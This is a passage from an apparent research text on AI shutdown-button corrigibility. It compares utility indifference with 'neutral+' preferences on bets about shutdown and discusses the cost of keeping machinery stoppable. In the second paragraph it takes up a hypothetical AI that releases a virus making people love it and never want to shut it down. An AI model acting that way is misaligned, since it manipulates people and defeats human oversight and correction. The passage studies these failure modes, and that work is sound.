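Utility indifference handles bets on the button worse than neutral+ preferences do. Audere points out that a utility-indifferent agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely, because it considers only what happens without a press. A neutral+ agent with equal exchange rates refuses because it counts both outcomes. It can still lose a great deal on bets about its own shutdown, but only at odds that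 look favourable under its exchange rates.

A commenter on Audere's post doubts that sane pure bets is desirable. He imagines an AI that could raise human intelligence through careful studies, or faster with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the button is equally unlikely to be pressed either way, the condition favours the virus. This is a good reason not to treat ordinary maximisation as the ideal, but it doesn't support Neutrality, because a neutral agent also releases the virus if doing so gives better results at each length.

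### How much to spend on staying stoppable

Audere treats weak indifference as following from one way of formalising the 2015 bans on preventing and causing a button press, and sane pure bets as following from a formalisation of the demand to maximise Uₙ. Under those formalisations, any agent that meets all three requirements has circular preferences. A neutral+ agent obeys both bans but doesn't meet the strict reading of the demand to maximise Uₙ.

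The design meets the weak reading only if developers give the agent useful goals at each trajectory length and exchange rates that suit its work. Those goals must include whatever good conduct people would otherwise secure by threatening to switch the agent off. POST guarantees none of this, because it leaves the agent's goals open.

The weak reading also allows a requirement that the strict one excludes, which is that the agent use resources to keep other machinery stoppable. Soares and colleagues noted in 2015 that this conflicts with maximising Uₙ, unless Uₙ happens to reward it. An agent that gives up paperclips to repair its button or test a new machine is no longer purely maximising. It can still be competent if it gives up a limited number, just as a competent factory manager pays for fire inspections. Someone still has to set that limit, and with a neutral agent, developers would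 do so through the strength of the goals they add.
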